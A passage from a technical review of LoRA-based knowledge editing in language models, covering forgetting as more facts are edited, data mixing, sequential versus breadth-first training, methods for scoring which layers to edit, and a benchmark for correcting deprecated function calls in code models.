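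Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that rank matters only when successive tasks change the weights in similar directions. On a series of language tasks, forgetting was 8.8%, 11.1% and 10.8% at ranks 4, 8 and 16, so rank made little consistent difference. In Steele's fitted formula, forgetting increases as the tasks' directions move apart, the opposite of what the overlap account would suggest. The evidence for this is mixed. The raw correlation on an image benchmark had the reverse sign, which Steele attributes to differences in task difficulty. These experiments compare whole tasks, so they are weak evidence about which individual facts an edit disturbs.

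The main limitation of these comparisons for editing is that they all measure general ability rather than the few facts that overlap strongly with an edit's target. The restraint may also weaken over successive edits. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and those with the lowest ranks forgot fastest.

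## How the damage depends on the number of facts and the training procedure

LoRA edits of the same rank, in the same matrices, can leave a model almost intact or severely damage it. Some of that difference comes from how many facts are edited and how the training presents them, rather than from which layers are changed.

### From one fact to three thousand

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, measured how a model's other knowledge changes as it is trained on more new facts. They generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, and put them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct several times, changing the worked examples in the prompt each time. The model always answered 2,732 questions correctly ("highly known"), sometimes answered 3,931 correctly ("maybe known") and never answered the other 14,373 correctly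 ("unknown"). They then trained adapters on between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts and sorted all the questions again. They counted a question as worsened if it moved to a lower category and improved if it moved to a higher one.

The adapters had rank 1 and changed only the feed-forward matrices, of which Llama has three per layer. Training consisted of ten passes over the data in batches of 16, at a learning rate of 0.001. The table gives the results when the training data contained only the new facts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids false answers that people commonly give.

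| New facts | Share worsened | Share improved | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.677 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.682 | 0.359 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.021 | 0.615 | 0.305 |
| 50 | 0.148 | 0.060 | 0.660 | 0.306 |
| 100 | 0.172 | 0.067 | 0.663 | 0.304 |
| 500 | 0.195 | 0.096 | 0.649 | 0.290 |
| 3,000 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.579 | 0.294 |

Effectiveness was never the problem, since the adapters learned at least 98% of the new facts in every row.

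After training on a single fact, most questions that changed category moved only slightly, and only five fell from highly known to unknown. One wrong answer in ten is enough to take a question out of the highly known category, so a tiny change in the weights can move borderline questions either way, and 0.053 probably overstates the damage a user would notice. After training on ten facts, 409 questions fell from highly known to unknown, which is 15% of those the model had reliably known.

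The gains also overstate the improvement on other facts, because the test questions include the trained ones. With 3,000 trained facts, those facts account for about 0.14 of the 0.222 gain, which leaves roughly 0.08 for facts the adapter never saw.

Some of the recorded losses aren't lost knowledge. Asked where the cinematographer Amir Mokri was born, the model said "Iran" before training and "Tehran" afterwards, which Pletenev and colleagues list as a negative shift. Asked which region the snack batata vada comes from, it went from "India" to "Maharashtra", which they count as a gain. Both answers just became more specific. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites earlier findings that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds rather than a loss of capability. Refusals are a clearer example of such a change. The unedited model declined to answer 3,189 times, the one-fact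 model 758 times and the ten-fact model never. Neither share measures the harm done when a model stops admitting ignorance.

### Why ten facts did more harm than fifty

The ten-fact model repeated the same answers much more often than the unedited model. Its number of distinct answers fell from 48,136 to 22,804, and it answered "Alençon", a town in Normandy, 9,393 times. The unedited model gave its most common answer, "Animalia", 661 times. Over-represented answers account for 29% of the 409 full losses. Only 4% of the losses involved an answer from the training data, so the model was mostly not repeating what it had memorized.

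The number of training steps can't explain the jump from one fact to ten, because either set fits into one batch of 16 and ten passes therefore meant ten updates. The content of the examples seems to matter more. When Pletenev and colleagues trained on one unknown fact and ten highly known ones, again for ten updates, 0.118 of the questions worsened and MMLU stayed at 0.672. Training on ten unknown facts did about twice as much harm. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison. Accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown facts, and stayed stable when the training data contained only known ones.

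Two effects probably explain the uneven pattern. With ten examples, a crude change that favours one type of answer everywhere may reduce the training loss quickly, and nothing in the data penalises it. Fifty varied questions make that shortcut less useful, because an answer that suits one of them is wrong for the others. Beyond 50 facts, the number of updates rises (from about 40 for 50 facts to 1,900 for 3,000), and the damage grows again. Pletenev and colleagues likewise associate the runaway answers with small training sets made up largely of new facts. They saw a similar pattern in Mistral-7B, whose TruthfulQA score dropped sharply between one fact and ten and recovered a little at 100, so the ten-fact result is unlikely to be specific to one model.

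As the number of facts grew, a larger share of the full losses fell on questions whose relation was of the same broad type as one in the training data: 27% at ten facts, 45% at 50 and 51% at 100. This would be expected if facts interfere when their representations overlap. But the questions fall into only 92 such types, and a larger training set covers more of them, so the share would rise somewhat by chance.

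Limited adapter capacity is a less likely cause of the damage. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter on Qwen2.5 models. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward matrices of all 32 layers, with about 1.8 million trained parameters, could store more than 1,000 bits for each of 3,000 facts. A short name needs far fewer. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did find that recall falls as facts are added at a fixed rank, and falls sooner at lower ranks. This limits how much an update can learn, but the damage here began long before the adapter reached that limit.

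### Mixing in known facts and paraphrases

When the training loss covers only the new answers, one remedy is to also train on facts the model already knows. Pletenev and colleagues tried adding one or ten known facts per new fact and, separately, one or ten paraphrases. The table shows the share of questions on which the model did worse after training.

| New facts | Nothing added | 1 known | 10 known | 1 paraphrase | 10 paraphrases |
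|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.118 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.158 | 0.154 | 0.187 |
| 50 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.181 | 0.154 | 0.204 |
| 500 | 0.195 | 0.191 | 0.213 | 0.194 | 0.250 |
| 3,000 | 0.235 | 0.202 | 0.149 | 0.230 | 0.253 |

The paper calls adding known facts the winning strategy, which seems too strong. Adding one known fact per new fact helped in five of six rows, usually by a little, and adding ten made things worse in four rows. The low figure of 0.149 at 3,000 facts came from an adapter that had learned only 48% of the new facts. The effect also varied by benchmark. At 3,000 facts, adding one known fact per new fact raised MMLU from 0.579 to 0.623 but lowered TruthfulQA from 0.294 to 0.257. Adding ten paraphrases per new fact lowered MMLU to 0.441 and left TruthfulQA slightly higher, at 0.305.

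All of these comparisons confound the number of examples with the amount of training. The number of passes stayed at ten, so adding ten examples per fact multiplied the amount of training by eleven. With 3,000 new facts, that means about 20,600 updates instead of 1,900, at the same high learning rate. The harm seen with ten extra examples may come from training too long. A fair test would hold the number of updates constant, or stop once the model had learned the new facts.

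Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, got a much larger benefit. They used LoRA to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J together, computing the loss on the answer but not the prompt. The neighbourhood score fell from 83.5 before editing to 34.7 after. Adding 15 paraphrases per edit raised it only to 38.0. Adding 20 random unedited facts per edit as well raised it to 72.0, with 98.8% of the edits still successful. This makes sense, because the paraphrases are all prompts where the new answer applies, and only the unedited facts train the model on prompts where it doesn't.

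Adding the random facts also made the model's text more repetitive. A fluency score that drops with repetition was 622 for the original model, 551 after training with paraphrases, and 352 after the random facts were added. Including some ordinary Wikipedia text in the training raised it to 609 and lowered the overall edit score by less than two points. Mixing in data evidently protects the kind of behaviour that the data contain, so thousands of short factual statements protect short factual answers but do little for running prose.

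The choice of data matters more when there is only one edit. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, Gangadhar and Stratos found the 15 most similar facts more helpful than random ones. They reached a neighbourhood score of 69.0, compared with 40.4 for plain fine-tuning and 78.1 for the unedited model. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) shows that learning one new text can make a model apply its content in unrelated contexts. Its two remedies, a form of text augmentation that rewrites the new text and a way of pruning the update, reduced this effect by 50–95%.

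### Edits made one after another

In the experiments with thousands of facts so far, the model was trained on all the new facts in one run. Editing studies more often make edits one at a time, each on top of the previous ones, which can do much more damage.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell by 71% with LoRA and by 89% with full fine-tuning. They tried several ranks and scaling constants for LoRA and reported the best result, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the drop. The score fell by only 11% with their own method, which needs a model with a special memory layer and updates only the memory slots that a fact uses unusually heavily.

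Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one at a time, with a cautious LoRA setting. MMLU was 0.6275 before and after, but perplexity rose from 9.8 to 29.0, with most of the increase in the first 100 edits, which brought it to 22.1. The MMLU test could easily have missed a loss of a point or two, because it appears to have used only 400 questions (every MMLU score in the study is a multiple of 0.0025).

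Anand also tested how the edited model handled documents that contradicted its memory of unedited facts. When a search supplied correct, outdated and misleading documents together, accuracy fell from 0.592 to 0.471. With a more aggressive LoRA setting, Mistral-7B dropped to 0.2125 on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options, while edit success stayed at 1.00 and the neighbourhood scores looked normal. The order of the edits also mattered. On Mistral with the cautious setting, damage scores differed by a factor of three across three orderings of the same 1,000 edits.

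Closed-form editors also do worse when edits are made in sequence. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which keeps its changes away from directions that old knowledge uses, both broke down within about 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Solving for all the edits at once still worked at 10,000 edits. They also proved upper bounds on how large the edited weights can grow. The bound rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, rises logarithmically if each edit protects the earlier edits' keys, and stays constant if all the edits are solved for together.

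They also derived a sequential rule that gives exactly the joint solution after every edit. It simplifies to

W′ = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where W is the matrix after all earlier edits, k and v are the new fact's key and value, and λ is the weight on new facts. The bracket is the error that the current matrix still makes on the new fact. A is the matrix C₀ from ROME's formula with the keys of every edit so far added, so the rule protects earlier edits as well as old knowledge. LoRA trains by gradient descent and has no such formula, but it can get a similar benefit by training on all the edits together.

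### Training order and batch size

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that much of fine-tuning's bad reputation as an editing method comes from training on edits one at a time. The usual editing code trains on one edit until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never returns, which they call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing over the whole dataset several times. They compared the two with one example per batch and all other settings the same. These are the results for AdaLoRA, with general ability averaged over five benchmarks.

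| Model and dataset | Edit success, depth-first → breadth-first | General ability, depth-first → breadth-first | Unedited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, ZsRE | 3.8% → 90.5% | 44.8 → 49.9 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CounterFact | 8.4% → 96.3% | 49.9 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 2.5% → 88.5% | 25.4 → 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | 5.1% → 95.5% | 19.1 → 39.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 3.4% → 90.6% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 58.5 |
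| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 8.9% → 97.0% | 41.7 → 53.2 | 58.5 |

The choice between depth-first and breadth-first training has a large and consistent effect on edit success. To find out which edits were lost, Yang and colleagues split 1,000 edits into five groups and measured success on each, using a different method that fine-tunes existing weights directly. After depth-first training on all five groups, success was 96% on the last group but 51% on the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. With breadth-first training, every group ended at 97% or more.

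Breadth-first training improved general ability in four of AdaLoRA's six pairs and reduced it in two, by more than ten points for LLaMA on CounterFact. In every case, general ability stayed below that of the unedited model. Breadth-first training therefore keeps edits from damaging one another much more reliably than it protects the rest of the model. The study also measured general ability instead of specificity, so its results don't show what happens to the facts closest to each edit.

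Yang and colleagues next increased the batch size. General ability rose substantially for direct fine-tuning, enough to overtake AdaLoRA, but only modestly for AdaLoRA. They attribute the difference to AdaLoRA's low rank, which already restrains the update. Larger batches also reduced success on reworded prompts, more noticeably for AdaLoRA. They think general ability improves because gradients from single examples vary a lot and destabilize the model. Averaging over different edits cancels changes that help one edit at the expense of others. But a larger batch also means fewer updates per pass, which could explain part of the gain.

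One study used breadth-first training, larger batches, and a layer and module chosen for each model to make 100,000 ZsRE edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Edit success was 99.8%, and the general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. The result can't be credited to the training order alone, because the method also restricts which weights it trains, but it shows that a model can take on this many edits without collapsing.

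### Damage that looks like a problem of location

The learning rate affects how much a model forgets, even among models that have learned equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fully fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at different rates and compared them at the same training loss. Those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the original models.

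They attribute this to the shift in representations growing roughly in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss levels off. For example, if a step of size a reduces the loss by a − a²/2, a step of 0.1 reduces it by 0.095 and a step of 1 reduces it by 0.5. The larger step therefore shifts the representations nearly twice as far per unit of loss reduction. *CapTrack* (2026) found the same trade-off for LoRA at ranks 8, 16 and 32, where higher learning rates improved the new task but worsened forgetting. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that the well-known result that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning holds when each method uses the learning rate that is best for learning, but lowering the rate for full fine-tuning can reverse it.

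The number of updates per edit matters for a similar reason. *LOKI* (2026) ran a rank-8 baseline for 50 updates on every edit with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its updates can stay large after the gradients have become small. If the model learns the new answer in ten updates, the other 40 can keep changing the weights with little benefit.

Comparisons between edits to different layers are easy to misread. Suppose LoRA is trained in all 32 layers and, separately, in only four, with the same learning rate and 50 updates each time. Adam moves each trained parameter about equally far in both runs, so the 32-layer edit may change the model's output up to eight times as much. The four-layer edit will probably look more specific, even if the four layers were picked at random. A 32-layer edit with a lower learning rate might have been just as specific.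 Showing that the location matters requires tuning the learning rate separately for each choice of layers and stopping both edits when the new answer is equally likely.

Published comparisons often fall short of this. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found LoRA the most disruptive editor it tested, "at least with the hyper-parameter setting used". The paper tuned LoRA for batches of 16 edits, then ran it at many other batch sizes. Other poor LoRA baselines, such as the plain LoRA that failed in Lin, Yu and colleagues' function-call experiment, could also need gentler training rather than different layers.

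### When edits arrive one at a time

Depth-first training became common because real corrections arrive over time. Yang and colleagues reply that one can add new edits to a growing dataset and retrain on the whole set, either after each edit or after collecting a few. If their reported speed on LLaMA-3-8B of about 0.27 seconds per edit held, retraining after each of 1,000 edits would take about 37 hours in total. Retraining after every 50 would take about 47 minutes but would leave some errors uncorrected for a while. Their main experiments had all the edits available from the start, so they are better evidence for periodic retraining than for updating a model as soon as each correction arrives.

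Keeping the old edits in the dataset protects only those edits. Protecting the model's other knowledge also requires training on unedited facts and ordinary text. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues object that such rehearsal takes more compute as the material to preserve grows, and is harder to arrange for models that have been through many rounds of training.

When there is only one fact to correct, breadth-first and depth-first training are the same. The remaining options are to use a low learning rate, stop as soon as the model has learned the answer, and add paraphrases and similar unedited facts to the batch. Gangadhar and Stratos's single edits, with 15 similar facts each, took about 1.4 seconds on GPT-2 XL.

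## How layers are scored for their importance to a target

Editing only selected layers requires choosing which ones to train. An importance score estimates how much each layer matters for a given answer before anyone edits the model. This is less work than editing each layer in turn and comparing the results, which would mean making and testing 48 edits in a 48-layer model. Some scores use activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes an input. Others use gradients, which describe how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights.

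### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues look for the activations that carry a fact by spoiling the model's input and then repairing one activation at a time. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle". Causal tracing needs three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
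2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. Everything after that point computes as usual.

The score for that token and layer is the indirect effect,

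IE = P_restored − P_corrupted

where each P is the probability of the correct answer. Meng and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten samples of noise.

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the representation of the subject's last token at layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) expresses such a recovery as a percentage of what the noise removed,

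100 × (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

which comes to about 47% here. The amount of noise matters. With a third as much, the probability fell so little that there was hardly anything to recover.

The representation at layer 15 contains the contributions of all the earlier layers too, so a high score there doesn't show that layer 15 supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored only what the feed-forward parts add. Restoring this for one layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the feed-forward parts and 1.6 for the attention parts. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

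*LOKI* fairly criticizes the analysis for crediting the middle layer of each window with the effect of all ten layers. It also describes the analysis as limited to one architecture, but Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with peaks at different layers. Individual facts can differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. A later reproduction, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported.

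Causal tracing requires many runs, though no gradients. For a ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model, restoring every representation once under each of ten noise samples takes 4,800 runs. Testing only the subject's last token takes 480.

### The mean squared gradient

A gradient covers all the layers with one forward and one backward pass. Lin and colleagues use gradients to find the layers that matter for each function call they want to correct. They give the unedited model the code that comes before the call and compute the loss L only on the tokens that name the up-to-date function. For the target torch.linalg.svd(), for example, the function's arguments and the surrounding code add nothing to the loss. They then compute the gradient of this loss for every weight that the edit could change. The score of layer i is

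S_i = (1/n) Σ_j (∂L/∂w_ij)²

where w_ij is the j-th of the layer's n editable weights. Finally, they average each layer's score over all the examples that call for the same function. Scoring took 52, 117 and 189 seconds on their three models. It happens once, before any editing, and adds about 0.1 seconds per edit.

To a first approximation, a small change of total size ε in layer i can lower the loss by at most ε√(nS_i). A high score therefore means a small change to the layer could make the new answer much more likely. Squaring removes the sign of each gradient, and the average doesn't show how sensitivity is spread across the weights. A layer with 100 weights scores 1 whether every gradient is 1 or one gradient is 10 and the other 99 are zero.

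Scores for different targets may also be on different scales. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. Its size is 0.9 when p is 0.1, and 0.1 when p is 0.9. Once squared, these values differ by a factor of 81, even if the same layers matter for both targets. Ranking the layers separately for each target and comparing the rankings avoids this problem.

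### Shared and target-specific layers

With scores for several targets, we can look for layers that matter to all of them. Suppose a model has five layers and a score of 5 or more counts as high.

| Layer | Target A | Target B | Target C | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 | Shared |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 | Specific to B |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Specific to A |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Specific to C |
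| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |

Layer 1 has the highest score for every target, so a method that used only the scores for A would edit layer 1 first. Lin and colleagues would freeze it because they think layers like this hold general knowledge. They would edit A in layer 3, B in layer 2 and C in layer 4.

Lin and colleagues fix the number of layers in each group in advance. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-Coder, they freeze eight shared layers and edit eight specific ones for each target. The choice of number can matter a lot. For example, freezing the two layers in the table with the highest average scores would freeze layer 2 along with layer 1, and B would lose its only specific layer.

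The classification also depends on which targets are compared. Suppose a fourth target, D, scores 2, 1, 7, 1 and 1 on the five layers. If A and D were the only targets, layer 3 would count as shared and layer 1 as specific to A, so an edit to A would train layer 1, which was frozen after the first comparison. With all four targets, no layer scores high for every target, so none would be shared. A would have no specific layer either, because layer 1 also scores high for B and C, and layer 3 for D.

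Lin and colleagues' targets are all function calls from eight Python libraries. A layer that scores high for all of them may be one the model needs to write any Python call. The comparison can't identify layers that matter for French grammar, for example, but not for Python. Such a layer could appear specific to one function, and an edit to that function would then change the layer.

### Comparing the old and new answers

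Layer Gradient Analysis also uses the gradient for the answer that the edit is meant to replace. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, define the score of layer L as

φ_L = Σ g_L · g′_L

Here g_L is the layer's gradient for the question with the old answer, g′_L is its gradient for the same question with the new answer, and the sum runs over a sample of edits. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Datta and colleagues compute the score for the feed-forward parts only, on about a tenth of each dataset, often around 100 edits. They exclude layers whose scores are outliers, including exceptionally high ones, and then use the highest-scoring remaining layer for every later edit.

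This score can disagree with the squared gradient. Take two layers with two weights each:

| | Old-answer gradient | New-answer gradient | Inner product | Mean squared gradient, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer X | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 7 | 2.5 |
| Layer Y | (3, 1) | (−2, 6) | 0 | 20 |

Layer Gradient Analysis would pick X, and the squared gradient would pick Y.

Datta and colleagues justify their choice with a bound on the size of the edit. Suppose the edit has to lower the new answer's loss by δ. To a first approximation, the smallest change to layer L that does this has size δ/‖g′_L‖. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so for a single edit with a positive score

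δ/‖g′_L‖ ≤ δG/φ_L

where G is the length of the longest old-answer gradient in any layer. A high score thus guarantees that a small change is enough, which Datta and colleagues expect to preserve unrelated knowledge better.

The exact size on the left depends only on the new answer's gradient, so the argument does not explain why the old answer's gradient is needed. With δ = 1, the required change is about 0.45 for layer X and only 0.16 for layer Y, yet the score ranks X higher. The justification for using both gradients is therefore experimental. When Datta and colleagues dropped the old answer's gradient in a test on one dataset, the results were identical for two models and much worse for the third.

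If an edit is supposed to replace one answer with another, a positive inner product also means that a small training step toward the new answer makes the old one more likely. This could easily happen when both answers are of the same type. For example, a training step on a layer that helps the model produce city names could raise the probability of both Paris and Rome.

Computing the score takes two gradients per edit in the sample. In Datta and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, scoring layers this way was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. Causal tracing sometimes took as long as trying every layer.

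### Activation strength

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, start from how strongly each layer responds to the target's prompt. They measure

‖σ(xW_fc)‖

where x is the input to the layer's feed-forward part, W_fc is the first feed-forward matrix and σ is the non-linear function applied to the result. This needs only a forward pass. On its own it is a crude guide, because a layer that responds strongly to every prompt would come out on top for every target.

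Their final choice also takes into account how far the layer's output has to move. If a is the activation just described, W₀ the second feed-forward matrix and v the output that would produce the new answer, they choose roughly the layer with the smallest value of

‖v − W₀a‖ / (‖W₀‖ ‖a‖)

with ‖W₀‖ the largest singular value of W₀. Suppose two layers both need their output to move by 6. One has a matrix of size 2 and an activation of length 1, which gives 3. The other has a matrix of size 3 and an activation of length 4, which gives 0.5, so the method picks the second.

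This ratio estimates how large a change the layer would need, relative to its existing weights. The smallest change to W₀ that moves its output by δ on input a is a rank-one update of size ‖δ‖/‖a‖, and dividing by the size of W₀ gives the relative change. The match is only approximate for Xu and colleagues' own method, which multiplies W₀ by another matrix instead of adding an update.

The final score takes more computation than a forward pass because it needs the desired output v for each layer, which ROME-style editors find by gradient descent. A complete edit took 18.6 seconds on average, about the same as AlphaEdit. Xu and colleagues edit the chosen layer and its two neighbours because they found this worked better than editing the chosen layer alone.

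### A score for each example

*LOKI* (June 2026) picks a new set of layers for every edit, using a score without gradients. It favours layers whose activations depend strongly on the model's final output and weakly on its input. The reasoning is that such a layer has kept the information relevant to the answer and discarded the rest. The score for input X and layer l is

HIB(X, l) = λ_y HSIC(Z_l, Z_out) − λ_x HSIC(X, Z_l)

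where Z_l is the activation inside the layer's feed-forward part, Z_out is the feed-forward output of the last layer, and λ_y and λ_x are weights that the user sets. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two sets of vectors depend on each other.

Measuring dependence takes several samples, but an edit supplies only one prompt. The method makes more by placing different passages, typically five, in front of it. The model itself generates these passages. For each version, the method averages the vectors over all the tokens, then computes how similar each pair of versions is at two places in the model. If the tables of similarities are K₁ and K₂, the estimate from m versions is

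HSIC = tr(K₁HK₂H) / (m − 1)²

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages and tr adds up the diagonal. The result is high if versions that are similar at one place also tend to be similar at the other. One forward pass provides the activations for every layer, and the method edits the three to seven layers with the highest scores.

Five versions are very few for this estimate. If the vectors in each set are all much farther apart than the distance at which the method counts vectors as similar, both tables have ones on the diagonal and almost zero elsewhere. The estimate is then about 0.25 whether or not the two sets are related.

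The ranking also depends heavily on λ_y/λ_x, the weight on the output relative to the input. In the reported settings, this ratio ranges from about 0.11 for Llama-3 on one dataset to about 21 for GPT-J on another. Layers score high mainly for having discarded information about the input when the ratio is low, and mainly for resembling the output when it is high.

Later layers probably have a scoring advantage whatever fact is being edited, because they are closer to the output. In 1,000 edits to Llama-3, *LOKI* mostly chose later layers. The choice of layers may therefore vary less between facts than scoring each edit separately would suggest.

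### Sensitivity, storage and safety

Gradient scores measure only a layer's sensitivity, which is how much the target's answer responds to a change in the layer. They are not evidence of storage, meaning that the layer's weights hold the information behind the answer, or of safety, meaning that an edit to the layer would leave other answers alone.

A layer doesn't necessarily store more of the target knowledge because the output is more sensitive to its weights. For example, a model with two layers of one weight each could have the output w₂w₁x, with w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 and x = 1. The gradient of the output is 0.1 for w₁ and 10 for w₂, so the second layer's squared gradient is 10,000 times the first's. But the model needs both weights equally, since setting either to zero makes the output zero. If both weights were 1 instead, the model would give the same output for every x, but the two scores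 would be equal. The score therefore depends partly on how the model divides scale between its layers.

Another reason to doubt that the squared gradient locates stored knowledge is that Lin and colleagues compute the loss on the up-to-date function, which the unedited model fails to suggest. A large gradient shows where a small change would help the model suggest that function. It doesn't show where the model stores the outdated answer, or whether any single layer stores it. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe the specific layers as storing knowledge of the function.

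Causal tracing gives somewhat better evidence of where a fact is stored, because it tests an answer that the model already gives. But it restores activations, so it shows where information passes through rather than which weights supplied it. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that facts are stored in the middle layers and test this by editing. They also conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one layer wouldn't show that the fact was stored there before. Later work also found that tracing scores are poor predictors of where edits succeed.

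Safety depends on inputs that these scores leave out. For a loss on a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix with input x is again an error vector e times xᵀ, so the mean squared gradient is

S = ‖e‖²‖x‖² / n

This score depends on the length of the input x but not its direction, so it can't reflect how much x overlaps with other inputs. Two layers can have identical scores even if a rank-one edit would shift the output for an unrelated input by 5% as much as the target's output in one layer and 60% as much in the other.

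Comparing several targets brings in some information about other answers, but not enough to establish safety. Layer 1 in the five-layer example is highly sensitive for both A and B. A small training step of size η on A changes B's loss by about

−η g_A · g_B

where g_A and g_B are the layer's gradients for the two targets. If these are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on B, however high both scores are. Freezing layer 1 might then give up the best place to edit A without protecting B. Conversely, a layer with modest scores for both could still do harm if the gradients point in opposite directions.

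Layer Gradient Analysis uses the same kind of inner product, which Datta and colleagues took from research that estimates how a training example affects a model's performance on a test example. An inner product between the gradients for an edit and an unrelated fact would directly, if approximately, measure how much the edit interferes with that fact. But both gradients in their score come from the same question, so the score contains no information about the answers to other questions.

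AdaLoRA's importance scores have a similar gap, because they come from a training loss that leaves out unrelated answers. They measure the importance of the numbers in the trained correction, not the original weights that other answers rely on. Every score |w · ∂L/∂w| is zero at the start of training, because the diagonal numbers are zero and, while they are, changing the columns and rows doesn't affect the loss. The scores become positive only as the correction starts to produce the new answer.

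Mixing unrelated facts into the training data can reduce the damage, but AdaLoRA's score still wouldn't measure safety. Because the score is an absolute value, a parameter that raises the loss can score as high as one that lowers it, so AdaLoRA may still assign rank to a harmful direction.

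## A test of freezing shared layers: correcting outdated function calls

A high importance score doesn't show that a layer is safe to edit. Testing that requires editing the layer and checking what else changes. Lin and colleagues did this for outdated function calls in code, in a study first posted in November 2025 and published in October 2026. They compared AdaLoRA edits to every layer with edits to only a few target-specific layers, with the shared layers frozen. The restricted edits changed far fewer unrelated answers, but they also trained far fewer layers, so the result doesn't by itself show that the choice of layers was responsible.

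### The benchmark

When the developers of a programming library want to retire a function, they usually mark it as deprecated, which warns users to switch to a replacement before the function is removed. The replacement can later be deprecated too. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated torch.gels() in favour of torch.lstsq() in 2019, then deprecated torch.lstsq() in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq() in 2021. Years of public code may include all three, so a model trained on that code can easily suggest an old one.

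In *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 pairs, each a deprecated function and its replacement, from the documentation and change logs of eight popular Python libraries. Lin and colleagues used these pairs to build the benchmark EDAPIBench. They found 65,596 pieces of public code that call one of the replacements, cut each piece off just before the call, and asked a model to write the next line. They kept a prompt only if the model suggested the deprecated function in all three of its attempts, so every edit corrects a mistake the model actually makes.

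They did this for three small code models. The filter left 1,401 edits for Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters), 905 for CodeGemma (2 billion) and 1,072 for DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). The edits cover over 70 deprecated functions, and PyTorch functions make up the largest share.

To test generalization, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each edit's prompt using 14 rules that change the code's form but not its behaviour, for example by renaming the variable "points" to "data_points". To test portability, they used another real prompt from the benchmark on which the model had made the same mistake.

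For the specificity test, Lin and colleagues drew 100,000 Python files at random from a large public collection and converted them to vectors with CodeBERT, a model that gives similar code similar vectors. For each edit, they took the five nearest prompts that involved neither the old function nor the new one. This gave 7,005 test prompts for Qwen2.5-Coder, and the unedited model's answers included 3,375 different functions.

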